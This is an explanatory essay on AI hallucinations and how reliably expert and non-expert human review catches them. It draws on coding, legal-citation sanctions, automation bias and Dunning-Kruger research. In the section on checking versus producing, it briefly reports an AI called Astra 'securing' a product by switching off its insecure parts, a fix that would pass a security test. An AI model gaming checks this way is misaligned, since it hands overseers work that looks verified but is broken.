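# AI hallucinations and human review: how much risk remains for experts and non-experts

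## Hallucinations, other errors and what a human check can remove

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI coding assistants, sometimes state false things as fluently and confidently as true ones. Researchers and users call this hallucination. With most of these tools, a person can check the output before using it, but people disagree about how much this helps. Some programmers consider hallucination a minor nuisance because the errors show up as soon as someone tries the code. Others think that even skilled reviewers miss too many errors, or that the value of a check depends entirely on whether the user knows enough to spot the mistake.

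Some hallucinations are much easier to detect than others. If a coding assistant writes a program that calls a nonexistent function, the program crashes when the programmer runs it, and the error message names the missing function. If a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, the answer may include a fictitious court case with two plausible parties, a year, a docket number and a summary of the ruling. The case reads like the real ones around it, so it stays in the brief until someone looks it up. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, the software developer Willison (2025) similarly argues that running code gives the user an automatic fact check, while prose requires a critical eye and some skill at checking facts.

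### Where authors draw the line

A hallucination is invented or false output that a model presents as fact. Ordinary bugs and faulty reasoning are different kinds of error. A program with an ordinary bug refers only to things that exist but gets a step wrong, for instance by ending a loop one item early. In faulty reasoning, a model can quote two real statutes accurately but draw a conclusion that does not follow from them.

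For code, *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) separates bugs from hallucinations by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without changing what it refers to. A sorting routine with a wrong boundary is a bug, since the algorithm is real and the repair is small. A program that imports a module nobody ever wrote contains a hallucination, because debugging can't supply the module and someone has to replace the line. In borderline cases, where a model picks a real function that is wrong for the job, the paper calls the choice an error if the function could satisfy some reading of the request, and a hallucination if the model's answer describes behaviour the function lacks.

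Other authors separate hallucinations from other errors differently. Willison uses the narrow sense and treats bugs separately. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) is nearly as narrow. It counts nonexistent libraries, functions and parameters, along with misuse of a library's data types, but not syntax errors, which it compares to bad grammar. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025) uses a broad definition that includes syntax errors, crashes, programs that run but do the wrong thing, and poor code quality. *CodeHalu* (2024) even classifies code errors as a subset of hallucinations.

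Usage of the term is no more consistent outside programming. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Others include answers that openly express doubt. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish the two, and 4 said they had done so in their own work. The distinction matters for human review because expressed doubt gives the reader a cue to check the answer, which a confident falsehood lacks.

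Whether an output is a hallucination also depends on what it has to be faithful to. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives an example in which a model receives a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. This answer is correct about the real world but wrong according to the passage.

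People disagree about human review partly because they define hallucination differently. "Running the code exposes it" is very nearly true if hallucination means an invented function, but false if it means any program that fails its requirements. *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, shifts between these meanings. It describes code hallucinations as easier to spot because the code doesn't work, then reports classifications that include logic faults and dead code (code that has no effect on the result), neither of which necessarily stops a program from running.

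The disagreement remains even when everyone adopts the narrow sense. Dasu and colleagues gave 17 models 270 impossible programming requests, such as to use a package that does not exist or to beat a proven mathematical limit. Of the resulting hallucinations, 43% were programs that compile and run, and whose only false claims are in the comments or the explanation. The requests were designed as traps, so this figure is weak evidence of the share in everyday work, but it does show that code can run despite containing a hallucination.

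### Silent errors and two kinds of check

A silent error is a mistake that produces no error message and leaves the output looking normal. Examples are the fictitious court case and an invoice program that prints the wrong total because it applies last year's tax rate. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), a case study from the car industry, has a category for such programs, which run without errors but don't meet the requirements. Whether an error is silent is a separate question from whether it is a hallucination, and often matters more to a reviewer.

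A person can look for errors in two ways. In an outcome check, they test the result, for example by running the program or searching for the citation in a legal database. In a process check, they follow how the result was reached, by reading the code or working through the argument. An outcome check can take little effort or skill. Anyone with access to the database can find out that a case does not exist, but finding out that a real case does not support the point the brief cites it for requires reading the judgment and knowing some law. Running the invoice program is also easy, but a user who doesn't know what the total should be can't tell from the output that it is wrong.

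Expertise depends on the task. A person is an expert if they could have done the work without the AI, and a non-expert otherwise. A cardiologist is an expert when an AI tool interprets a heart trace, but very probably a non-expert when it writes a script to sort a thousand traces.

### Counting the errors that remain

How many errors survive a human check depends on four quantities:

**residual errors = N × p × (1 − c × d)**

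N is the number of outputs and p is the share of them that are wrong, so N × p is the number of errors before review. The checking rate, c, is the share of outputs that the user checks. The detection rate, d, is the share of errors in the checked outputs that the user finds. Review removes an error only if the user checks that output and notices the error, so the two rates multiply.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs, 50 (5%) are wrong. The table shows how many errors remain after review by four hypothetical users.

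| Invented user | c | d | Errors removed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, checks nearly everything | 0.9 | 0.8 | 36 | 14 |
| Unskilled, checks half | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.5 | about 42 |
| Skilled, checks less than a third | 0.3 | 0.8 | 12 | 38 |
| Unskilled, checks everything | 1.0 | 0.3 | 15 | 35 |

In the last two rows, an expert who seldom checks leaves slightly more errors behind than a diligent novice, so skill alone is not enough. Careful checking also has limits, since a user who reads every line but recognises only three errors in ten still passes on the other seven.

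The detection rate also depends on the kind of error, even for the same reviewer. A programmer may have a d close to 1 for invented functions, provided that she runs the code, and a much lower d for a wrong tax rate. A reviewer with a good average may therefore still miss nearly all the errors of one kind.

The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely in the outputs the user checks and the ones the user skips, but users choose what to check. Suppose a user checks half of the 1,000 outputs and has a detection rate of 0.8. If the errors are spread evenly, 30 of the 50 remain. If the user is good at picking outputs that are likely to be wrong and the checked half contains 40 of the errors, 18 remain. If most errors are in outputs that look routine and the checked half contains only 10, 42 remain.

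There is some evidence for each departure from the assumption. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 11% of the chatbot users among them described adjusting their trust to the situation. One respondent would trust an answer fully where a mistake was acceptable and at 70 to 80% where the answer had to be right. These are self-reports, and the habit they describe depends more on the stakes than on the likelihood of error, so it might reduce harm without removing many errors. The experiment by Dasu and colleagues points the other way. The models handled 86% of misspelled package names properly but fabricated an answer for 94% of the correctly spelled fictional ones. If that pattern holds, someone who saves scrutiny for odd-looking requests would be checking the wrong answers.

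The number of residual errors doesn't measure harm. Fourteen errors in a list of restaurant tips matter less than one in a drug dose, so each error has to be weighted by the harm it could do. Review also takes time. In the first row of the table, the skilled user checks 900 outputs. If each check takes three minutes (an invented figure), that is 45 hours of work, or 75 minutes for each of the 36 errors found. She will also raise false alarms. If she wrongly rejects 5% of the 855 sound outputs she checks, she throws out about 43 good ones, more than the number of bad ones she catches. The formula leaves out review time, false alarms and any errors a reviewer might introduce by "correcting" something that was right.

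### Automation bias

Reviewers can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence themselves. The idea comes from aviation research. In the 1990s, psychologists studied how pilots in simulated cockpits used automated aids that were sometimes wrong.

The bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong suggestion. For example, a pharmacist enters the adult dose that the software proposes, although the chart gives the patient's age as six. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something that the software also missed. For example, an AI summary of a contract leaves out the penalty clause, and the manager who reads the summary doesn't look for one. Omissions are hard to catch in any review that starts from the output, because the output doesn't contain the missing information.

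Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system that usually works. They trace both to attention, though researchers had mostly treated them as separate problems. Complacency appears when a person has several things to do at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The person then watches a machine with a good record less closely, because the other work seems to need more attention. They report complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not get rid of it.

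Their review is older than today's language models, so it contains no rate for them. But it describes familiar conditions: a long run of sound outputs, a deadline and other work waiting. In the formula, wandering attention can lower c, when the user stops opening the output, or d, when the user reads it without really searching for errors. The quantities may therefore not be independent, because a tool with a lower p is right more often, which may lower its users' c and d.

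In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes a scale of reliance on AI. At the calibrated end, a doctor forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. At the uncalibrated end, the output comes to anchor the doctor's judgment, and the doctor settles disagreements by deferring to the system. Sánchez does not claim to have observed two types of doctor, and notes that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or studies of limited design.

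### Measuring reliance in both directions

Rejecting every AI suggestion would eliminate automation bias but make the tool useless. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore separates over-reliance, accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, rejecting correct advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) turned this distinction into two rates. In their method, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer. They exclude cases where the person's first answer matched the AI's, because no one can tell whether the final answer reflects good judgment or coincidence.

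Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong switch to the AI's correct answer. Say a bookkeeper has put 20 invoices in the wrong category, and the AI has the right category for all of them. If she adopts its answer for 12, her relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 60%.

Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. This rate is the most directly relevant to hallucination. If the bookkeeper had another 10 invoices right, the AI contradicts her on each, and she keeps her answer on 7, her relative self-reliance is 70%, and the remaining 30% is over-reliance.

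Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 online participants who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of about 30% and a relative self-reliance of about 72%. The researchers take the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

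That reading looks too generous. With only two possible answers, a self-reliance of 72% means that people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 28% of cases when the AI was wrong. They switched in 30% of cases when it was right, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad. Mostly they kept their original answers, and their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. A second group, who also saw the words that had driven the AI's verdict, did somewhat better, switching 39% of the time towards a right answer and 31% towards a wrong one. The two rates need to be read together, because a person who always ignores the AI scores 100% on self-reliance.

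The participants were crowd workers who, unaided, barely did better than chance on the task, so the numbers don't apply to a radiologist or a senior programmer. The method also requires a first answer from the person, a limit that matters for much of the evidence on AI review. Someone who asks an assistant for a program he could not have written has no first answer to keep or abandon. A study of such users has to count how many of the errors in the output they find.

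## The case that inspection makes hallucinations a minor problem

Willison wrote his March 2025 post in reply to a complaint he often heard from developers. They had asked a model for code and lost faith in the tool when it invented a method (a named operation in a programming library) or even an entire library. Willison thinks they gave up at the first and smallest obstacle. Running the program exposes the missing method even if the developer suspected nothing. The developer can then correct the line or paste the error message into the chat and let the model correct it.

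Many tools now check code automatically by running it, which can't be done with prose. In a coding agent, a model writes code, runs it, receives the result and tries again, so the agent often removes invented methods before the user sees the code.

In *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (2025), Thomas Ptacek, a developer at the hosting company Fly.io, calls hallucination "(more or less) a solved problem" for programmers. He notes that the parts of an agent that compile code and run tests are ordinary software, not AI. A compiler rejects a call to a nonexistent function however confident the model's output sounds. Ptacek limits his claim to software and allows that hallucination may still matter in some programming environments.

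Running the code takes almost no time or effort, and for invented functions it pushes both the checking rate and the detection rate in the residual-error formula close to 1. An agent that runs the code first also lowers p, the share of wrong outputs, before human review begins. Very little of this depends on skill, so someone who has never programmed gets nearly the same protection against a missing function as a senior engineer.

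Willison doesn't extend the claim to other errors. In the same post he says that the real risk is code that runs but does the wrong thing, which models produce all the time. Such code usually looks excellent, with sensible names and convincing comments, and he warns that this can lead a reader to skip the check. He also says that neither careful reading nor thorough automated tests can prove a program right, so the user has to try it by hand. In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, Willison (2025) describes the steps: putting the system into a known state, using the new feature, confirming that it had the intended effect, and then looking for unusual inputs that break it. Osmani similarly says in *Hallucination* that agents can repair what a test exposes, but that a wrong assumption remains if it happens to give the right output in every test.

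So "minor" describes hallucination in the narrow sense. For the remaining errors, this view holds only if people can check work with much less effort than it took to produce.

### Checking and producing

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Wei gives sudoku as an example in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*. Solving a hard puzzle may take half an hour, but anyone can check a finished grid by confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. Cook (2024) gives mathematical examples in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Multiplying two 1,000-digit primes takes a split second, while recovering them from the product is practically impossible. A student can test a proposed solution to a differential equation by substituting it into the equation, even if the technique that produced it was little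 better than guessing. Cook argues that an unreliable AI is acceptable where such a check exists.

A failing test plays the same role in programming. Suppose a shop's software refuses deliveries on 29 February. The developer writes a test that books a delivery for that day and watches it fail. The AI changes the code, and the test passes. In a second, the developer has good evidence that this fault is gone, without studying how the program handles dates. Willison starts every session with a coding agent by asking it to work in this order, starting with a failing test.

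The advantage disappears when the request leaves something out. Suppose a clinic manager asks an AI for a booking page where patients choose a time and receive a confirmation, but doesn't mention that two patients must never get the same slot. The page works when she tries it and passes a test for everything she asked for, but it double-books patients on the first busy Monday. To find this fault in advance, a reviewer would have to work out what the page ought to do, which is much of the work of designing it. Keles argues that a machine can check only the facts that someone chose to state, and doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system. Willison quotes someone who found that an AI called Astra had secured the insecure parts of their product by turning them off, which would have passed a security test.

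Sudoku is easy to check because its rules are complete and well known. Sudoku and factoring both belong to NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. That makes them good illustrations, but we can infer little from them about checking a booking page or a legal memo. Cook notes that showing that a solution exists is typically easier than showing that none does. Similarly, a reviewer can prove that a booking page has a fault by finding one double booking, but can't prove that it has none with any number of successful bookings.

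A defender of the view can reply that users choose what to delegate and what to accept. If a model returns 900 lines of tangled code, the developer can send it back and ask for short pieces with a test for each. This reply seems right, and it preserves much of the argument. But it works only when users can tell that the check is inadequate, and the clinic manager had no sign that anything was missing.

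### The argument from responsibility

Legal citations are harder to check than code but easier to check than ordinary prose. No compiler rejects a fictitious case, but a lawyer can look one up in about a minute. Because the check is so quick, judges have argued that a fabricated citation is a failure of diligence by the lawyer who signed the brief and vouched for its contents, whatever software produced it.

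The Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026) that the duty to verify citations applies "no matter the tools attorneys use", as AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* reports. The Seventh Circuit, another such court, remarked that checking citations is "easier now than ever", as quoted by the law firm Kegler Brown. In England, the High Court's *Ayinde* judgment requires lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, according to Burges Salmon's *Professional conduct and AI*. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes competence, supervision and candour to the court as duties that a lawyer cannot delegate. Judge Scott Schlegel, a member of the American Bar Association's AI task force, said "Just do your job and read the cases" in an interview in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking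 down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in which Judge Failla of the federal court in Manhattan objected to a lawyer submitting cases without reading them. She wrote that she does not oppose the use of AI in legal research and writing.

Another judge of that court went further and treated a fake citation as proof that nobody had checked it. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a lawyer told the court that she checks citations by hand against legal databases. Magistrate Judge Gorenstein called it obviously false that she had done so in this case, because such a check "would have instantly shown" the problem, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026). In effect, he assumed a detection rate of 1 for invented cases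 and inferred a checking rate of 0. That inference is sound for cases that don't exist. It would be weaker for real cases with misstated holdings, which a reviewer reading in good faith can miss and which Gorenstein left out of his count.

Programmers hold themselves to the same standard. Ptacek tells developers that they have always been responsible for the code they merge into a shared project, and Willison argues that the human must be accountable because a computer can't be.

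The argument seems right about who is to blame for an error, but it doesn't show that anyone will catch it. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* recounts a case in which an Illinois court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000 in December 2025 over false citations. The firm's policy required lawyers to review AI output meticulously. The partner who drafted the text had eleven years' experience, and she and several colleagues had published articles on the dangers of unverified AI. She knew that other partners would review the brief, and they did, but the lead lawyer did not regard checking the cases as part of his final review. Everyone involved was answerable for the brief, yet the invented case reached the court, where opposing lawyers spotted it.

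Opposing lawyers don't always check citations. ABA Journal reports that in a Minnesota case, a lawyer had not checked the other side's nonexistent citations, and the court complained that it should not be "the last line of defense". *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who accepted responsibility for the errors in a filing despite receiving it at the last minute. That was honourable, but the judge still had to deal with the false citations.

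Penalties probably make some lawyers more careful, but the lawyer in Judge Failla's case cited another nonexistent case after the court had warned him. He had put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Sanctions orders can't show how common such failures are, because a lawyer who finds a fake citation before filing leaves no court record.

### Matching review to the stakes

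Few practitioners claim to check everything equally. In *How to tackle unreliability of coding assistants*, published on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, Böckeler (2023) describes what she considers before relying on a suggestion. She asks how quickly she can find out whether it works and how far she can trust that test, especially if the AI wrote it. She also asks how much a mistake would matter and how long the code will stay in use.

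Her examples show how she applies these questions. When a chatbot proposed an HTML element she had never heard of, she found out whether it worked by opening a file containing it in a browser. Unfamiliar infrastructure code (the scripts that set up servers and networks) usually takes much longer to verify. For a security setting on a web application, she used a trusted reference instead of relying on the chatbot's answer. She gives throwaway prototypes little scrutiny.

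A simple inequality expresses the same idea. Checking an output is worthwhile when

**p × d × L > t**

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d the detection rate, L the loss if an error gets through and t the cost of the check. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer finds 80% of the errors she checks for, and a check costs $3 of her time. Then checking pays once an undetected error would cost more than $75. A quick test lowers t and a reliable one raises d, so Böckeler's questions about feedback fit the inequality as well as her question about stakes does.

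Newer advice on coding agents is similar. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, says that a solo developer with no users and a team maintaining a ten-year-old application face different review problems. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, says that leaving code unread is acceptable if its bugs can hurt only the person who made it, but grossly irresponsible if other people depend on the software.

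The rule works only if the user can estimate the loss. Böckeler knew nothing about the setting she was asked to configure, but she knew that it concerned security. A novice might take it for a formatting option. Users can also misjudge p, particularly when they base their estimate on a tool's good record. The American Bar Association advises in Formal Opinion 512 that AI tools designed for legal work may need less independent verification, particularly if the lawyer's past experience gives a reasonable basis for relying on them. An article in the National Law Review criticises this wording, which Mississippi's bar has copied. The criticism has some force, since a good record also led people to monitor machines less closely in the experiments Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

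### Whether reviewing takes longer than writing

Many programmers object that they could write code faster than they could review every line a model writes. In his 2025 post, Willison answers that they have neglected the skill of reading and reviewing other people's code, and that generated code is good to practise on. Ptacek also considers reading others' code part of the job. He reads generated code line by line and edits nearly all of it before merging.

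A practised reader of code isn't necessarily faster than a competent writer, even though lack of practice may well explain why some developers find review so slow. The person who writes a routine knows why each line is there, but a reviewer has to work out the reasons, and for a subtle routine that could take longer than writing it. Developers' impressions of their own speed don't help much. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026) recounts a study by the research organisation METR in which developers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when they were actually 19% slower.

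Willison has since moved away from line-by-line review. In October, Willison (2025) suspected that knowing when to skip it was becoming a key skill, and found the thought "deeply uncomfortable". By May 2026 he no longer read every line of even his production code. He compared the agent to another team in a large company. If that team built an image-resizing service, he would use it and read its source only if something went wrong. The comparison troubled him because an agent, unlike a team, has no professional reputation to lose. He also worried about "normalization of deviance", in which people grow used to a risky shortcut because it hasn't hurt them yet. In August, Willison (2026) wrote that reading every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change.

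Developers then rely less on reading the code and more on testing it, and some think the testing has to be stricter as a result. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in a passage quoted by Willison that production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by humans. He lists automated tests, security reviews and daily fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs to see whether it breaks.

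An experiment could test whether Willison or the objectors are right. Researchers would randomly assign comparable programming tasks to developers who write the code themselves, developers who review every line of generated code, and developers who only test generated code. They would time the whole job, including repairs, and count the faults found over the following months, because a faster review that missed more errors would not settle the question. They would also need to repeat the comparison as the reviewers gained practice. If Willison's original reply is right, line-by-line review will become faster than writing without letting more faults through. If experienced reviewers still took longer than writers, the objection would stand, and the case for generated code would depend on the results from the developers who only tested it.

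## The case that inspection cannot be relied on

People distrust human review for two reasons. Some think that even skilled people review AI output poorly, because it is harder to judge than it looks. Others think that skilled people review it well enough, but that many users lack the skill. If the problem is missing skill, a company can solve most of it by sending every AI-written change to a senior engineer, but doing so would help little if even skilled people review poorly.

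### Visible errors as a warning

A week after Willison's post, the software engineer Krycho, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, agreed that invented functions are the least dangerous errors but drew the opposite conclusion. Whether a function exists is one of the easiest facts to check about a program, because a tool can look it up without running anything. Krycho argues that if a model gets even that wrong, it will certainly get subtler things wrong too, so he thinks the developers Willison was answering were right to lose confidence.

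He claims that professionals can use the tools only if they expect any generated code to contain errors, including some that surface in production at the worst possible time. He thinks Willison works well with models because Willison has learned to expect this. The two therefore disagree less than their tone suggests, and mainly about what a newcomer should conclude from a first bad experience.

Krycho's inference from visible errors to hidden ones is plausible but weak. A model may invent a function because the library changed after its training data ended, which is little evidence of whether it can apply a tax rate. It is worse to infer from a lack of visible errors that there are no hidden ones, and more tempting now that coding agents fix most invented functions before anyone sees them. A developer who waits to see an invented function before becoming suspicious may never see one, even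 if subtle errors are as common as before. In a footnote, Krycho objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model does something different when it is wrong, and he says it doesn't. If he is right, there is no reason to expect a wrong answer to look different from a right one.

### Approving without understanding

Krycho's argument covers how many errors to expect, but not how many a careful reader would find. Spinellis, a professor of software engineering, addressed the reader's side in May 2026 in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. His main point is about what happens to a programmer's understanding.

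Suppose a programmer has to add refunds to a payment system she has never seen. Without AI, she must learn how the system records a payment before she can write anything useful. If she misunderstands it, her change will probably fail, and she will find out. Spinellis calls this check a control gate, and it happens as part of the work. With an AI agent, she receives a finished change that has already passed the automated tests. She reads it and approves it because it seems to make sense. Nothing tests whether she understood it. Spinellis concludes that a programmer needs to understand the system better when working with AI than when working without it.

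She now has to judge both the code and her own understanding of it. Psychologists call the second task metacognition, which includes noticing that she is confused and deciding how sure she is that the change is correct.

Spinellis says that fluent output makes both parts harder. Human programmers make mistakes for many reasons, such as inattention, a misapplied rule or overload, and a second person who thinks differently can often spot the result. A model produces likely continuations of text, so its faulty code resembles correct code and lacks the awkward name or half-finished comment that might have revealed a colleague's confusion. Spinellis adds that automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a duplicated routine or overlook a missing error handler.

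The control gate was never quite as reliable as this account implies. Programmers have long pasted code from websites and changed lines until the tests passed. Spinellis would call that hacking rather than programming, and he says it seldom gets anyone far. AI gets them much further, which is enough for his argument. A bigger weakness is that he infers from general psychology that reviewers fail, and reports no count of the errors they missed. His closing advice to be even more vigilant is also odd, because extra vigilance helps reviewers who know which part confuses them, and he is worried about those who don't.

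Some programmers choose to accept only code they understand. When a model proposes a fix that ezyang (2025) doesn't understand, he tells it to try a different way until the change is "obviously correct". He reasons that code takes so little effort to generate that he can discard a version without regret. This habit filters out code he knows he doesn't understand, but not code he wrongly believes he understands, since that code will also seem obviously correct. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) relies less on the reader's understanding. He wants tests and manual checks to prove that the code works, and reserves review for questions of risk, intent and accountability. The reader's misunderstandings then do less damage, provided that the tests cover what matters.

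### The illusion of explanatory depth

Spinellis supports his claim about false understanding with the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to think they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil tested it. They used examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding to teach participants a seven-point scale, and had them rate their understanding of 48 items such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain the items than before.

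People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One possible reason, which *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses, is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it does it. A person who can pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may feel they know how Bluetooth works. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a function called "convert_to_local_time". She can see from the name what the function is for, and may therefore think she knows how it handles the night when the clocks change.

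Researchers have found the illusion in experts as well as novices, which supports the view that even skilled review is weak. But Rozenblit and Keil's participants were not reading code, and Spinellis says only that the effect could well apply to it. A code reviewer can also trace the whole mechanism line by line on the screen, whereas someone explaining a zipper has to work from memory. The illusion therefore accounts for skimming better than for careful reading. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also mistake what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI for something they already know.

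### The argument from missing skill

The view that the risk depends on the user rests on a different argument, which has three premises:

1. People often ask an AI for work that they lack the skill to do themselves.
2. Judging whether the work is right takes the same skill as doing it.
3. People who can't judge the work will miss most of its errors.

**Conclusion:** people will miss most of the errors in exactly the work for which they most need the AI.

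The weak premise is that judging work takes the same skill as doing it. It comes from *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, where Kruger and Dunning (1999) said this is "often" true, whether people are judging their own work or someone else's. In their example, a person needs to know the rules of grammar both to write a grammatical sentence and to notice when a sentence breaks them.

They also gave exceptions, such as basketball coaches who understand the game but can't dunk, and art appraisers who can judge calligraphy but whose hands are too unsteady to produce it. These exceptions have little bearing on code or legal memos, which take no physical skill to produce. Their example of a golfer who hits the ball onto the hood of a parked car is more useful, because the golfer needs no expertise to see that the shot went wrong.

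People can often judge work they couldn't do themselves by its effects. A homeowner who couldn't repair a boiler can tell whether the radiators are warm, and someone who can't program can tell whether a script has renamed her holiday photos. The argument from missing skill would fail if every error had such a noticeable effect, but some don't. A boiler can heat the house well while leaking carbon monoxide, which the homeowner can't smell, so he needs an alarm or an engineer to detect the leak.

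The premise that judging work takes the skill to do it is much harder to dismiss if it is limited to errors whose effects the user wouldn't notice in time. Those effects may come months later, occur only in rare cases, or fall on someone else. They may also be in plain view but look normal to a user who doesn't know what the right result would be.

People may also learn less from bad results than one would hope. To explain why students who had taken tests all their lives still misjudged their own ability, Kruger and Dunning suggested that people seldom hear criticism, that in some settings they never find out that a decision was poor, and that a failure can have many causes. For example, a shopkeeper who runs out of stock after following an AI's forecast might blame the supplier instead of the forecast.

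Expertise depends on the task, so users can't be divided into clever and foolish ones. Scientific American describes the blind spots as pockets of incompetence that everyone has.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect and its critics

Both groups of doubters cite the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most. Spinellis infers from it that junior programmers are more at risk of accepting faulty code. Kruger and Dunning gave Cornell students tests of humour, logic and grammar and asked them how they ranked against their peers. Across four studies, the lowest-scoring quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. The researchers attributed this to a dual burden, in which a lack of skill makes people perform badly and also keeps them from realising it.

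Two of their experiments come closer to reviewing than the self-rankings do. In one, 17 of the lowest scorers in grammar and 19 of the highest came back after several weeks to grade five other students' tests. The high scorers' grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the low scorers, where 1 would be a perfect match. So the weaker students could judge other people's work to some extent, but much less well. The groups were small, though Ehrlinger and colleagues (2008) cite another study in which less skilled people were worse at judging other people's responses.

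In the other experiment, 140 students solved ten logic puzzles about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The lowest-scoring quarter got 0.3 right on average but thought they had got 5.5. Half the students then worked through a short training packet, while the rest spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. Afterwards, everyone marked their own answers as right or wrong. The training helped the lowest scorers see errors they had missed. Those who received it judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly on average, compared with 3.5 for those who didn't.

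Critics of the Dunning-Kruger effect have mostly challenged the self-rankings. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) trace this criticism to Krueger and Mueller, who argued in 2002 that statistics could explain the pattern without any lack of insight. People in the lowest quarter rank, on average, at about the 12th percentile by definition, so almost any mistake they make about their rank will be an overestimate. PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* shows this with 1,154 fictional people given random test scores and self-rankings. The bottom quarter "overestimated" themselves by 37.5 points.

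If students' self-ratings were random, the top quarter would underestimate themselves as much as the bottom quarter overestimated themselves, which Kruger and Dunning didn't find. But people also tend to rate themselves above average. If every student guessed the 62nd percentile, the bottom quarter would be about 50 points too high and the top quarter only about 25 points too low. That would roughly reproduce the lopsided shape of Kruger and Dunning's graph, even if strong and weak students had the same self-knowledge.

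A prominent piece of the critics' evidence is weaker than it looks. Gignac and Zajenkowski found in 2020 that 929 people misjudged their own intelligence by about the same amount, however intelligent they were. Participants rated themselves by marking one of 25 boxes, which the researchers converted to IQ scores. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, points out that box 20 became an IQ of 135, higher than 99% of people have. Someone who marks box 20 more likely means the top fifth, or an IQ of about 112. If so, the conversion inflated errors at the top and shrank them at the bottom. Hiller admits that he hasn't proved this, since he can't know what the participants had in mind.

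*The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) defends the original explanation. Dunning cites a study that sorted economics students by their earlier grades instead of their scores on the exam they were estimating, which removes one source of the artefact. The effect was smaller but still present. He also cites two studies, each with over 3,500 respondents, in which the model that best fitted the data assumed that weak performers were worse at judging their own answers. *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (McIntosh and Della Sala, 2022) replies that this assumption improved the fit only slightly and accounted for a small fraction of the pattern.

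Later that year, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Skill and self-knowledge*. They gave 151 students and graduates visual puzzles with two possible answers each, and measured skill on one set and self-knowledge on another. Participants rated their confidence after each of the 90 answers in the second set. Weak performers were less able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, but they were also less confident than strong performers. On average, they were about as confident as a strong performer who had got a puzzle wrong. The researchers found that low scores, not poor insight, produced the overestimation. They conclude that weak performers judge themselves with worse information but process it just as well.

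### What is left of the argument

The argument from missing skill depends on unskilled people being worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, whether or not they are arrogant, and the two sides agree that they are worse at this. Even if the graph of self-rankings is almost entirely an artefact, the grading experiment and the confidence ratings still support the claim that people who lack the skill catch only a small share of errors.

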